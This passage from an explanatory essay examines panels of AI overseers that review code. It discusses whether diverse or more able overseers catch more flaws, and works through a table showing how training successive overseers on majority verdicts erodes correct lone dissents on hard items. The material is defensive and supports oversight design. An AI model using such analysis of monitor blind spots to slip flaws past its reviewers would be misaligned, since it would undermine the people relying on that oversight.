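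Romaniega argues that the theorem really depends on having an agent that can make progress where the others get stuck. He also proves an opposite theorem, in which ability beats diversity, by changing the assumptions. In his version, one member of the diverse group sometimes makes a solution worse, and the search stops if two agents keep undoing each other's changes. This is another reason to choose a panel's overseers for the specific problems they catch and not simply for being different.

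Another advantage Hong and Page's agents have over a voting panel is that they all recognize a better solution as soon as someone finds it, so nobody can outvote a lone discovery. Overseers have a similar advantage only if someone can verify an objection, for example with a test like the one for the skipped permission check. If the other eight simply vote on whether the flaw is real, the ninth overseer's different way of reading code may not help the company.

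### Training new overseers on the panel's verdicts

A company could also lose minority views when it replaces its overseers. Because labels from engineers are expensive, the company may train new overseers on *consensus labels*, the old panel's majority verdicts. These labels are often more accurate than any one overseer's, but they contain no new evidence about the items the panel got wrong.

The earlier example of easy and hard items shows what could happen. Each of nine overseers was right on 85% of easy items and 30% of hard ones, and 80% of items were easy. Suppose each new overseer learns to be right on each kind of item as often as the old majority was, and errs independently of the others within each kind. The company then repeats the process with the new panel's verdicts:

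| Generation | Each overseer, all items | Each overseer, hard items | At least one of nine right on a hard item |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 74% | 30% | 96% |
| Second | 82% | 9.9% | 61% |
| Third | 80% | 0.08% | 0.8% |

The company would see its overseers' average accuracy rise from 74% to 80%, but the chance that at least one overseer gave the right verdict on a hard item would fall from 96% to under 1%. Many of the first generation's correct dissents were probably luck, but they would have given an engineer a reason to check those items.

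Training only on unanimous verdicts would not solve the problem. About 96% of those labels would be right overall, but almost all the ones on hard items would be wrong, because nine overseers that are each right 30% of the time on such items are far more likely to agree on the wrong answer than on the right one.

These figures come from a simple calculation, and real models may learn differently. A new overseer might learn a general rule from the easy items that also works on some of the hard ones. The same process of learning from consensus labels would improve accuracy on every kind of item if the overseers were right more often than not on each kind and erred independently within it.

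To find out which effect it is getting, the company could have engineers label a random sample of items, including unanimous ones, and test each new generation of overseers on that sample before it replaces the previous generation. The company could also keep one or two old overseers on the panel. If one of them starts flagging changes that all the new overseers approve, an engineer should check some of those flags before the company trains another generation.
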